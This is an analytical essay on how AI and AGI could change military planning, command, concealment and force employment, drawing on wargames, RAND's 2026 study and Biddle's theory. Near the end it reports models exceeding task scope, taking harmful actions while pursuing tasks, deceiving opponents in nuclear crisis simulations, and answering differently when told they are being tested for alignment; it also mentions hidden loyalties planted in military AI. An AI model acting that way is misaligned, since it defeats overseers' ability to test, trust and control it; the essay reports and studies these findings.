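*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a 2025 CSIS study by Jensen and Strohmeyer, proposes replacing large headquarters with small staffs that direct AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own. The study compares three designs. In the first, each staff section, such as intelligence or logistics, has its own agent. In the second, rival teams of agents each write a whole plan, and the commander chooses among them. In the third, called the Adaptive Staff, people and agents continually revise plans as new information arrives.

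The study drew on three workshops with experienced officers. To test the designs, the researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude how each design would handle a Chinese blockade, a campaign of missile and air strikes, and an amphibious landing. The answers from all three models favored the Adaptive Staff.

The result shows which design the models' answers favored, not which would work best in a war. The three models were trained on much of the same writing and may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak further evidence. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the study, and Strohmeyer worked for Scale AI, a company that supplies AI planning tools to the military. The study is more useful for its list of ways such staffs could fail. Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that an enemy could jam the links between agents, feed them false data or target the few people trained to direct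 them.

### What officers do with the tools

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 wargame at the Army War College in which one team used Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. Donovan produced a plausible plan that ignored resource limits. The team discovered the flaw 30 minutes into the game, but one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the mistake.

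In another exercise, students planned a response to a Chinese cyberattack without mentioning Taiwan, and the AI did not raise it either. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, but they conclude that generative AI cannot, by design, reason about unprecedented situations. One omission is too little evidence for that, especially since the students made it too, and GPT-4o is a poor guide to what newer models can do. The first exercise is more worrying, because people could be even less likely to notice a better model's rare mistakes.

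At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, a few students could use a language model in four of the five planning exercises of 2024–25. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, found that these students used it mostly at the start, to understand the mission, and less when they developed and compared plans. They also consulted it more on subjects they did not know. One artillery officer was eager to use it when he had to plan supplies or information operations, but he was also less able to recognize a bad answer in those subjects. The findings come from surveys and usage records, so they don't show whether the tool improved the students' plans.

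### The cost to officers' skill

Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warned in an August 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay that reliance on AI could erode officers' skill and judgment. The Pentagon was then bringing more capable AI into operations and training. CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) introduces the essay.

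Most of the evidence for such a loss comes from civilians. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes research at the Wharton School in which people relied on a language model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. Just Security cites another study, which suggests that continuous use of AI might reduce the skill of doctors who perform endoscopies. Neither study followed officers over a career, so the size of the effect in an army is unknown.

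The concern is still reasonable, because officers learn to plan partly by doing the routine work that AI now does for them. If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, far fewer junior officers will get that practice, and the army will have fewer candidates for its next senior planners. The loss would matter most when the enemy jams the network or corrupts the data. Jensen and Strohmeyer want officers to be ready to take over then, but daily reliance on AI may weaken the skills they would need. Regular exercises without AI could preserve some of those skills but would take up training time.

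### Which judgments the software has taken over

In the missile launcher example, software can now do most of the work of gathering data and recognizing the truck. It can also rank the weapons that could destroy the truck, but this involves some judgment, because someone has to decide how to weigh a faster strike against the fuel it uses. Once that choice is built into the software, it applies to every target. The best system in the third DASH trial did something similar with whole plans, within goals and limits that people had set.

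With Maven, people still approve the targets and order the strikes, but they do so faster. How much judgment they exercise depends on whether they have the time and knowledge to refuse. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, argues that the scarcest resource in an AI-assisted headquarters is "the willingness to say no." An officer who approves every recommendation has in practice automated the decision, even if the rules require human approval. The military could check for this by tracking how often operators reject a recommendation and how often they are right to do so.

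Language models make the boundary between prediction and judgment less clear, because they help planners prioritize targets and propose courses of action, which involves both. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner 2026) predicts that AI will improve strategic planning but will not be reliable for judgment. In the war with Iran, people still chose the aims and decided whether more strikes would serve them. AI let them carry out those choices, including any mistaken ones, much faster.

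The experiments also leave out much of the skill that Biddle's theory is about. The DASH trials tested plans for aircraft and other weapons in a simulation, and the school exercises tested planning on paper. None of them required a machine to time an artillery barrage to an infantry assault, or to decide when to commit the last reserve while the front was giving way.

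## A 2026 RAND study of AI's effect on concealment, numbers and command

The American trials tested AI as an aid to existing staffs and weapons. In January 2026 RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the American military, published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a study of what could happen to warfare once human brainpower is no longer a bottleneck. Burdette and colleagues (2026) divide war into contests that they call building blocks and examine how AI could affect each one. They call their assessment preliminary, and their main finding is that the American military "might need to change important aspects of how it traditionally operates."

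The report's reasoning draws on military history, a mathematical model of attrition and some computer science, according to ScienceBlog's summary, *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. Its conclusions are forecasts, since no two armies have yet fought each other with AI of this kind. The case for numbers assumes a sophisticated opponent of roughly equal standing, so it has little bearing on wars like the one against Iraq in 1991.

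Three of the contests are relevant to the modern system: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, and centralized against decentralized command. The fourth is cyber offense against cyber defense, where AI could help defenders by writing software with fewer flaws, according to the report.

### Numbers against quality

For decades the Pentagon has preferred a few excellent, expensive weapons. Burdette and colleagues argue that AI could make a larger number of cheaper ones the better choice. A robotic aircraft needs no life support, ejection seat or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years, as it would a missile. According to ScienceBlog, China's crewed J-20 costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would.

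This contest tests differential concentration, which means gathering superior numbers at one point. The RAND argument relies on Lanchester's square law, a formula from the First World War era in which numbers count for more than the quality of each weapon.

Suppose one side has A aircraft, each of which destroys enemies at rate a, and the other has B aircraft, each of which destroys them at rate b. Every aircraft can attack any enemy, and it moves on to another target after each kill. The losses on the two sides are then

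dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight, so the side with the larger of aA² and bB² wins if they fight to the end. Doubling the lethality of each aircraft doubles a side's strength, while doubling the number of aircraft quadruples it, because extra aircraft add fire and also give the enemy more targets to deal with. According to *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, a force twice as large was only twice as powerful in earlier warfare.

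The report's historical example is the German Me 262 of 1945, the first operational jet fighter, which was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D. By the square law, three times as many P-51Ds would have cancelled that advantage, since three squared is nine. Burdette and colleagues suggest that a ninefold advantage in quality is probably about the largest anyone can expect against a capable peer.

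ScienceBlog applies the same ratio to 300 advanced robotic jets and 950 cheaper drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 304 left, the square root of the difference. If each drone has a 1 percent chance of shooting down a jet in any given minute, and each jet has a 9 percent chance of shooting down a drone, the jets destroy about 27 drones in the first minute and lose 9 or 10 of their own. But the jets have lost 3.2 percent of their force and the drones only 2.8 percent, so the jets' position gets worse every minute.

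At the estimated price ratio, 950 drones would cost as much as about 202 J-20s, so the larger force would also be cheaper. In the past, a side that wanted to overcome better weapons with numbers usually had to spend more in total. The comparison may somewhat overstate the drones' cost advantage, because the J-20 is crewed and an uncrewed advanced jet might cost less.

### How far to trust the square law

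Small changes to the example would make the jets win, although ScienceBlog says that the drones win "every time." Against 850 drones instead of 950, the jets would win and have about 99 left. They would also beat all 950 if their advantage were eleven to one instead of nine to one.

The result also assumes that every aircraft can join the fight. If the aircraft met in a series of single combats, each side's strength would rise in proportion to its numbers, not to their square. The jets would have a strength of 9 × 300, or 2,700, against the drones' 950, and would destroy every drone for the loss of about 106 jets. Matching the jets would take 2,700 drones, which would cost nearly twice as much as 300 J-20s. Real battles fall between these two cases, and *Drones and the Changing Character of War* notes that adding forces stops helping once there is no room for them. At Goodwood the British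 had many more tanks than they could get into the battle at once.

Biddle argued that none of the usual ways of assessing military power had been empirically proven. The Dupuy Institute's summary of his argument gives as examples Lanchester's theory and the rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers. Such models also usually leave out force employment.

This omission matters because the law treats lethality as a fixed property of each side's weapons. In the simulations of 73 Easting, the same American force lost either 2 vehicles or almost 50, depending on what the Iraqis did. Even the Me 262's advantage varied with how both sides fought, and Allied pilots learned to catch the jets during takeoff or landing. In the example, a tactic that moved the ratio from nine to eleven would reverse the outcome.

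The square law is therefore a poor basis for predicting who would win a particular battle. The argument about cost is stronger. If AI lets an army buy several adequate aircraft for the price of one excellent aircraft, the army can more easily afford a larger force, whatever the exact formula relating numbers to strength. How much the extra aircraft help still depends on whether they can find the enemy and survive the approach, which the second contest covers.

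### Hiding against finding

Burdette and colleagues expect the fog of war to persist, and perhaps worsen, because AI can help forces hide as well as find each other. Concealment still seems to be the part of the modern system that AI is most likely to threaten, since software can combine satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals faster than any analyst.

The RAND study describes "fog of war machines," programs that plan and run deception. Such a program could direct a swarm of decoys, generate false radio traffic, and move troops when no satellite is overhead. It could also deliberately reveal a few real units to make the enemy less sure which of the others are fake. The army could then hide among false targets without having to become invisible.

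Geist and Blumenthal (2019) had already argued in *Military Deception*, an article for War on the Rocks, that misdirection was winning against attempts to see everything, and they used the same name as the report for automated deception planners. Edward Geist is also one of the report's seven authors, so the two works are not independent support for the idea. The article also describes a way to make detection harder. Software that detects fakes has to learn from genuine examples, so an army could add signs of forgery to its own genuine radio traffic to teach the enemy's software the wrong difference between real and false.

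Armies have always used deception, but unevenly. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies invented whole armies to mislead the Germans about where they would land. The RAND study notes that many such successes depended on talented amateurs. An AI program could plan deception continuously, working out how to cause the most confusion with limited decoys, transmitters and time.

Suppose an army has 100 real vehicles and 900 decoys, and the enemy's software classifies 90 percent of each correctly. It marks 90 real vehicles as real, but also 90 decoys, so half of the strikes on marked targets hit decoys. If the software improves to 99 percent, it marks 99 real vehicles and only 9 decoys. The hiding side then needs 9,900 decoys to restore even odds, or decoys that are harder to tell from real vehicles. Better detection can therefore make hiding much more expensive, though still possible.

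The report also argues on mathematical grounds that combining data from many sensors is hard. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. If three sensors each detect ten vehicles, there are about 13 trillion ways to match up the detections. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because NP-hardness concerns exact answers to the worst cases. Computers routinely find good approximate answers to many such problems, and an army that wants to hit most of its targets does not need a perfect match.

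The more convincing argument is that even a superintelligent system cannot analyze information it does not have. If a decoy and a tank look the same to every available sensor, the system cannot tell them apart. The hiding side also has incomplete information. It may not know which sensors the enemy has or whether the enemy believed its last deception, and it could use thousands of decoys to fool a camera while a different sensor reveals the real vehicles.

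There is also some tension between the report's first two conclusions. Decoys work best when the attacker's weapons are scarce or expensive, because wasted shots are then harder to replace. If AI makes accurate weapons as cheap and plentiful as the report predicts, an attacker facing 100 vehicles and 900 decoys might strike all 1,000. Decoys would then have to cost less than the weapons that destroy them, which may be feasible for an inflatable tank but is harder for a decoy that moves, gives off heat and transmits signals.

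The limited evidence suggests that deception is still useful on a heavily watched battlefield. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls that his first mission in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, in January 2025 was to make a fake radio call for the Russians to overhear. A program could make such calls all night. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, quotes the view that the information environment has become "much less transparent," and reports that American officials expect AI to make this worse.

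An enemy can also attack the data before any analysis begins. Probasco (2026) warns in *The Data Is the Target* that relying on AI to analyze large amounts of data makes corrupting the data a military strategy. A 2021 paper from the Australian Department of Defence similarly argued that AI was better and much faster than people at picking objects out of a cluttered background, but that an enemy could fool it. The paper summed up AI's main use in war as "find and fool."

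### Who decides when communications fail

The third contest concerns the independence of small units. The modern system needed them to act independently because headquarters could not see the ground in front of them. If AI could observe all of that ground and make faster, better decisions than any sergeant, that reason might disappear.

Burdette and colleagues expect mission command to last, meaning that senior leaders will still set a goal and leave subordinates to decide how to reach it. They expect neither a single AI general nor swarms that decide everything for themselves, because they see information, more than intelligence, as the main constraint on command. A unit at the front may know which bridge is down, while headquarters knows where the enemy's reserves are heading. AI could improve the reasoning of both without giving either the other's information.

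Faster machines could even strengthen the case for local decisions, because communication accounts for a larger share of the delay as decisions get quicker. Suppose a human staff takes 20 minutes to make a decision, and jamming delays reports from the front by another 10. AI might cut the 20 minutes to a few seconds, but reports would still arrive 10 minutes late, and a vehicle moving at 30 kilometers an hour covers 5 kilometers in that time. Software on the vehicle could respond at once.

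AI may also spread skill more widely through an army. Armies send hard decisions upward partly because experienced commanders are scarce, but an army can copy good software to every unit with a computer that can run it. Headquarters would still have the wider view and need to coordinate the units, so it could not leave every decision to them.

Enemies have good reason to cut the links in command networks. Jensen and Strohmeyer write that China plans to disrupt American decision networks with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes, which makes large central staffs vulnerable. CNAS (2021) advised the Pentagon to stop trying to regain the lopsided information advantage it had in 1991 and to pursue "degradation dominance" instead, which means fighting better than the enemy when both sides have poor information.

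*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* lists very high unit readiness and proficiency as the first prerequisite for mission command. Software that works well only when connected to a distant data center would not meet that standard. People would also have to state their goals clearly enough for a machine to follow when nobody can correct it. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, expects the commander's intent, the statement of what an operation is meant to achieve, to be decisive in war fought faster than humans can think.

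### The case for a transparent battlefield

Many people in the American military expect sensors to defeat concealment. A passage in Air University's *Human Machine War* describes soldiers as already fighting on "an increasingly transparent, lethal battlefield," though it still considers close combat unavoidable. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, goes further. Its *Offset X Evolved* (2025) describes the beginning of a "war of machines" in which transparency favors defense but also raises the risk that someone will strike first.

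The best argument for this view is that an army has to hide continuously and from every kind of sensor. A decoy tank may look right in one photograph, but over a week nobody refuels it and no crew sleeps nearby. An observer with cheap drones could notice this, and AI makes it possible to watch thousands of objects for that long. Drone pilots over the front in Ukraine could already see more targets than they could hit.

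If headquarters could see everything, it would have good reason to run the battle directly, since it could coordinate units that each see only part of the fighting. Russian command posts already do this on a small scale when they guide infantry by drone and radio. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) describes the temptation to micromanage a war from "an all-seeing HQ," but the experts it cites prefer to use AI to support initiative at lower levels. They point out that large headquarters are large targets, and one American general called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts."

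Both forecasts could be right in different places. The RAND argument is stronger for operations across hundreds of kilometers than for a squad crossing a watched field. Near the front, thousands of drones can observe the same field from a few hundred meters away, and decoys have to survive close inspection. Farther back, an army has more room to move, and the enemy has fewer sensors over any one spot. Central control also works better where fiber-optic cables or satellite links survive than where the enemy cuts or jams them.

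### What would remain of the modern system

If the report is right, soldiers could still hide, but they would depend more on what their army supplies and less on their own fieldcraft. A squad could once hide with little more than a hedge and some discipline, whereas hiding among false signals takes decoys, transmitters and a program that tracks when satellites pass.

Differential concentration would also persist, and it would become more valuable because the square law favors the side that brings more weapons to the same fight. The attacker must gather those weapons without revealing where. Deception could solve this by making several false buildups look as convincing as the real one, which would also keep the defender's reserves in the wrong sectors. Drones have made such buildups very hard to conceal in Ukraine, so this part of the forecast faces the greatest obstacles.

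Small units would keep their independence, though software might make many of the decisions sergeants make now. Dispersion is less secure because the report predicts that accurate weapons will become cheap. The report's three contests do not directly test cover, suppressive fire or combined arms. They also do not establish how much depth a defender would need against thousands of expendable aircraft.

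Burdette and colleagues recommend that the American military use AI in ways that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience." According to ScienceBlog, they also expect the advantage to go to whichever side reorganizes best, which may not be the side with the best algorithm. Biddle could accept most of this because it is about force employment and people would still have to work out how to reorganize an army.

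## A hypothetical army whose judgment is supplied by AGI

The RAND study leaves it to people to work out how to reorganize an army around AI. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) might do that work, along with much of the later planning and deciding. Would Biddle's skepticism about new weapons still apply to an army with such a system?

His skepticism depends on two premises. One is that technology affects battles through force employment, so the same weapon can produce a rout or a stalemate depending on how both armies fight. The other is that force employment comes from people and is scarce and slow to learn. If both are true, a new weapon will rarely transform war on its own, because an army can buy weapons much faster than it can learn to use them well.

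Force employment would still matter with AGI, but people might no longer have to supply it. If software could place troops, time a bombardment and hold back a reserve as well as a good officer can, an army could copy that skill onto every computer it owned. Even if Biddle is right about every battle he studied, his skepticism about technology-driven military revolutions would then not follow for AGI.

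The strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith argues in *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) that AI acts directly on the thinking that produces a strategy, as well as on the means of carrying it out. Zweibelson, in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finds the old claim that war itself never changes more convincing for tools that obey humans than for tools that form their own ideas about war. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), say that AI is already shifting authority over decisions because it selects the information and options that commanders see.

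None of this shows that AI can exercise military judgment. Smith treats that as an open question, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect judgment to stay with people. But skeptics about AGI cannot rely on the record of earlier weapons alone. They have to argue that machines will not supply the skill, or that an army could not use it if they did.

### 73 Easting with AI in place of skill

Biddle's simulations of 73 Easting give a rough idea of how much such skill might matter. Applying them to AI is an extrapolation he did not make.

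An AI adviser could have corrected two of the Iraqi brigade's errors without any new weapons, by telling crews to dig in below ground and by raising the alarm when an observation post missed its radio call. In the simulation, correcting both errors raised American losses from 2 vehicles to almost 50. The alarm would need little intelligence, since a timer could trigger it. Digging in takes longer, but the division moved toward its blocking position on February 24 and did not fight there until February 26.

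An adviser that corrected only one error would have achieved little. The Americans lost 5 vehicles when only the positions were improved and about 2 when only the warning was improved. AI that is good at some military tasks could therefore seem almost useless until it can handle the others.

Suppose a defense collapses if any one of ten tasks goes wrong. Software that gets each task right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, gets all ten right only 35 percent of the time. At 99 percent, it gets all ten right 90 percent of the time. Few real defenses are this fragile, and the simulation tested only two errors. But trials of AI on single tasks could badly understate the value of a system that can do all of them.

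AI could also help an attacker keep formation. The simulated American regiment lost more than 25 vehicles when it arrived in a long, straggling column and 2 when it kept its formation. Software could do part of this work well, by tracking each vehicle's position, fuel and breakdowns and adjusting everyone's speed, but keeping formation also depends on drivers and mechanics.

### When only one side has AGI

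The effect of AGI would depend on which side had it. In 1991 the Iraqis made many serious mistakes and the Americans made few, so an AI would have had more to correct on the Iraqi side. Biddle suspected in 1996 that skills as poor as the Iraqis' were more common than some analysts assumed. If he was right, many armies could gain a great deal from AGI. It could help a weak army avoid the mistakes that have kept American casualties low.

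A strong army would gain in other ways. Biddle pointed out that an attacker needs "flexibility, initiative, and insight" to exploit often unexpected mistakes, and an AI might notice openings that a human staff would miss. American units also have room to improve, since they regularly lose to the resident force at the National Training Center.

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) makes a much bolder forecast in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay on AGI, *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is mainly concerned with superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, which he expects soon after AGI. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the Coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He attributes that advantage to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, stealth, sensors and tank sights. By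 his figures, the Coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks.

Aschenbrenner does not mention Iraqi errors. He counts the time the Iraqis had to entrench as an advantage for them, although the Republican Guard used that time badly. Technology alone could probably have won the war for the Coalition, so the analogy gives some support to the claim that a large lead brings victory. But Aschenbrenner also says the leading side could destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties." The Coalition's low casualties in 1991 depended on Iraqi mistakes as well as American equipment, and a more skilled rival might not make those mistakes.

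Aschenbrenner's conclusion could still be right for reasons other than the analogy. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which would be a much larger lead than any in Biddle's cases. He also expects sensors good enough to find the quietest submarines. If similar sensors could find hidden troops on land, they would meet Biddle's condition for the end of the modern system. An AI able to make those discoveries could presumably plan battles too, so the leading side would gain skill and technology together. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction could slow things down.

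His forecasting record so far is mixed. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective on the essay, finds its dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) places Aschenbrenner among those who expect powerful AI to bring a "decisive strategic advantage." It also cites Hendrycks and colleagues, who suggest that a country with the only superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. That comparison has a weakness similar to that of the Gulf War comparison, because the Spanish fought alongside many thousands of local allies.

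Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any country is likely to get far enough ahead. A country that feared being left behind might sabotage its rival's AI projects or even attack them with missiles. The period in which only one side has AGI could then be short, or war could start before the leader was ready to fight.

### When both sides have AGI

Biddle's theory predicts that new weapons have little effect on the outcome when armies are equally skilled. If two armies had equally good AI, neither would have better judgment, and the outcome would depend more on numbers, equipment, terrain and the will to continue. Attackers could also suffer very heavy losses, as they did in the simulation of 73 Easting in which the Iraqis made neither error.

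Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, imagines a faster war in *Humanity's Last Order*. AI systems fight the opening battles with thousands of drone swarms while other systems attack enemy computers and satellites. They study what worked and reprogram themselves during the battle, and by the end of the first day they may be ten times better at fighting. A small initial lead could then grow quickly. But Lacey allows that both sides might run out of drones and missiles before either wins, or that the losing side might refuse to give up. Soldiers would then have to finish the war on the ground.

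Armies with similar AI might also share its blind spots. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) warns of "algorithmic monoculture", in which reliance on the same models leaves fewer people who can see what those models miss. Every unit in an army could fall for the same trick, and two opposing armies could each ask their own copy of the AI what the other was likely to do. Aschenbrenner thinks China could steal an American AGI, which would give China both the AGI's skill and a way to predict its opponent.

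It would also be hard to tell who was ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that AI can't be counted as planes or missiles can, and that different countries will probably disagree about how it affects the balance of power. Forecasters before the Gulf War had a similar problem because they could count Iraqi tanks but had no good measure of Iraqi skill. If an army's skill came from software, an update could change it overnight. Two governments could then both expect to win, which would make war more likely.

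People might struggle to stop such a war once it had started. In a podcast by Luisa Rodriguez, one speaker asks how anyone could control escalation or end a war if the fighting moved too fast for people to respond. Zweibelson's article opens with a fictional war in 2030 in which an American and a Chinese AGI destroy each other, along with nearly all advanced technology, within hours. The story illustrates a fear and is not evidence for it, but it is still a practical question who could order a ceasefire and whether the order would reach the machines.

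### A ruler who distrusts his officers

Rulers who fear a coup often keep their armies clumsy, because the independence and joint training that make officers skilled can also help them conspire. AGI might let such a ruler have a skilled army anyway.

An AI that only advised human soldiers would solve part of the ruler's problem. Tank crews could get good local decisions from software the ruler controlled, instead of from a lieutenant used to acting on his own. But tanks and infantry would still need the large joint exercises that such rulers restrict.

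Biddle lists other barriers to the modern system, and AI would lower some more than others. Short-service conscripts learn too little, but step-by-step guidance from AI could partly make up for that. Officials who prefer buying equipment to paying for training could buy some of the skill as well. But a ruler who refuses to give up territory for a defense in depth could still refuse if AI recommended it.

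The problem would change more if machines replaced the soldiers. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator could program a robotic army to obey him perfectly, with "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions." *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Forethought's report on how small groups could use AI to seize power, points out that even dictators need people to fight for them. Military AI loyal to one leader would remove that constraint. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs about $18 an hour to operate and could fall below $1, though building robots that match people at every task would take much more technical progress.

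The ruler would then have to trust whoever built the machines. Forethought warns that developers could give an AI a hidden loyalty that is very hard to detect, and that hackers could take control of robots already in service. Even a small compromised force might be enough, since past coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions. A ruler who once set rival generals against each other might do the same with AI systems and prevent them from sharing information, but these precautions would bring back some of the poor coordination that AI was supposed to fix.

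Biddle attributes much of the gap between armies to politics, and political obstacles usually change slowly. An AGI that got around these obstacles could improve many armies within a few years, including some that the United States now expects to beat easily.

### Whether troops could carry out the plans

AGI could advise a tank crew on where to dig in, but that advice would not improve the crew's aim. The simulated Iraqis at 73 Easting had American-quality crews. An adviser that improved only the real Iraqi brigade's decisions would therefore have raised American losses by less than the simulation suggests, perhaps by much less.

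The war in Ukraine is a partial test. Russian command posts guide barely trained soldiers by drone and radio, and those soldiers still die in great numbers. People also panic and desert, and a better plan doesn't necessarily prevent this.

This objection is strong for an army of people but much weaker for drones, which don't panic and need software updates instead of months of practice. Even for human troops, it applies less to mistakes in placing reserves, choosing a route or timing a withdrawal, because avoiding these requires less of each soldier than crossing a field under fire does. AGI would probably help an army's headquarters first and its infantry last, unless machines took over much of the infantry's work.

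### Learning a war before it starts

No army has much data about its next war. Plummer notes in *The Case for Caution* (2025) that autonomous systems need good sensors and clean data, which no battlefield can guarantee. In one test, marines inside a cardboard box approached an autonomous weapon, and its sensors failed to detect them.

In the Air Force trial where AI planned better than people, the best tool had an advantage that a real headquarters would lack. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington 2026) reports that the vendor of this tool, whose plans were 97 percent viable, had cleaned up the spreadsheets and standardized the data before the software received the problem. In a war, somebody would have to do that work quickly while the enemy tried to spoil the data. The trial did ease the worry about hallucinations, or made-up outputs, since Henley reports that its organizers saw none.

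Lacey replies that the American military already has recordings of its training and thousands of simulations. An AI could learn the routine parts of force employment from these, which would be enough to correct errors like those of the Iraqis. The recordings and simulations are less useful against an enemy who does something new.

What the AI learns also depends on how its trainers score it. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on military decisions, warns that rewarding a model for enemy casualties or captured territory can reproduce old fallacies of attrition. In Biddle's terms, a system rewarded for holding ground might crowd its troops into the front line, as the British did in March 1918.

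Lack of data is a weaker objection to AGI than to current software. Human officers also start wars with little experience of them, and AGI by definition learns about as well as skilled people do. The armies of 1914 took nearly four years to develop the modern system. An AI might interpret the same evidence in days, but it would still have to wait for battles to learn what the enemy does. This is a reason to doubt Lacey's suggestion that AI systems would become ten times better in a day, unless they could fight many informative engagements in that time.

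Annett and Giordano warn that adversaries can corrupt data or manipulate models without firing a shot, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever enemy to change the problem once AI can solve it. These are good reasons to doubt that a fixed program would keep winning. But adapting takes skill, as the Taliban's slow and uneven response to American bombing showed. If AGI adapts faster than a human staff, an enemy's ability to adapt is a reason to use it.

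### Whether commanders would let it decide

Lacey expects AI to control the opening battles entirely. He thinks a military that keeps people "in the loop" to approve each action, or "on the loop" to watch and intervene, will lose because an enemy AI will act while they decide. Officers would instead write a statement of intent before the war, perhaps tens of thousands of pages long, and the AI would follow it. He would leave the decision to start the war to people, but systems could defend themselves if attacked.

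So far, governments have adopted AI more readily than they have given it this authority. In August 2026 NATO declared its own version of Maven fully operational, according to Smith. Richards and Arrington describe Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026 to scan intelligence and give commanders options within seconds, but which leaves the choice of targets to people. Annett and Giordano want military doctrine to preserve "decisive human judgment." The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed how contentious the limits can be. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) raises the question of how people will retain control of AI-driven war at machine speed.

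Reluctance may fade with use. Henley quotes an Air Force officer who began the planning trial as a skeptic and came to trust the software as a starting point. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat worry instead that officers will defer to the machine and stop developing the rapid grasp of a whole situation that Clausewitz thought a commander needed. Officers would then keep formal control but lose much of the ability to use it.

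Lacey may also overstate how much authority an AI needs. The two Iraqi errors at 73 Easting came from decisions that officers could have made hours or days earlier. A commander could have read the AI's advice, asked questions and still had time to dig. Seconds matter when missiles are arriving or drones are fighting drones, but the depth of a defense and the position of its reserves usually don't change that fast. An army could therefore get much of AI's value by using it only as an adviser, as long as its commanders listened.

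### How AI behaves when it has authority

Mission command depends on subordinates who stay within their superior's intent. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company said the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). The same month, Anthropic reported that its models had taken harmful actions while narrowly pursuing tasks it had given them.

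These were not military systems, but the fault would worry a commander, because an AI that pursues its objective past its instructions could strike something the commander meant to spare. OpenAI caught the problem before release, but in a war the developer would be under much more pressure to deploy the model anyway.

Human officers also exceed their orders, so AI should not be held to perfection. But a flaw in a shared model could affect every unit on the same day, not just the one regiment a headstrong colonel commands.

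*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested a more political kind of judgment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The models reasoned about each other's beliefs and often tried to deceive. They could reduce the level of violence, but they never accommodated the opponent or withdrew.

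Deadlines changed the results. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game it played without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline and won three-quarters of those with one. There were only a few games of each kind, the models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, and running a nuclear crisis is different from running a battle. Even so, the games show that a model's conduct in an exercise without a deadline may be a poor guide to its conduct under time pressure.

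Telling a model that it is being tested can also change its answers. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 20 models rated their willingness to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. In half the trials, the prompt opened with a statement that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. This statement lowered the average rating from about 21 to 7, and ratings fell for every model.

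The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Probability of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 models with it. The scenarios were very simple, and Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were being deceptive. But an army that tests its AI with obvious safety questions could learn little about how the system would weigh success against civilian lives when nobody mentions a test.

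These findings are serious objections to giving AI wide authority now, but less serious objections to using it as an adviser whose plans people check. They also concern reliability more than ability, and a capable but unreliable commander could still be very dangerous to its enemy. An army that used one would not necessarily lose, though it would face greater risks of escalation, killing civilians and losing control of its own forces.

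### Whether past false alarms are a fair guide

Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official, makes the historical case for caution. In the 1950s the US Army reorganized each division into five "battle groups" to fight a war with tactical nuclear weapons. This "Pentomic Army" proved too weak for prolonged combat, and the change took nearly a decade. In the 1990s the Pentagon adopted concepts built around precision weapons and later had to scrap some of them. In the early 2000s the Army began redesigning itself around the automated and uncrewed formations of a program called Future Combat Systems, then canceled the program after spending tens of billions of dollars.

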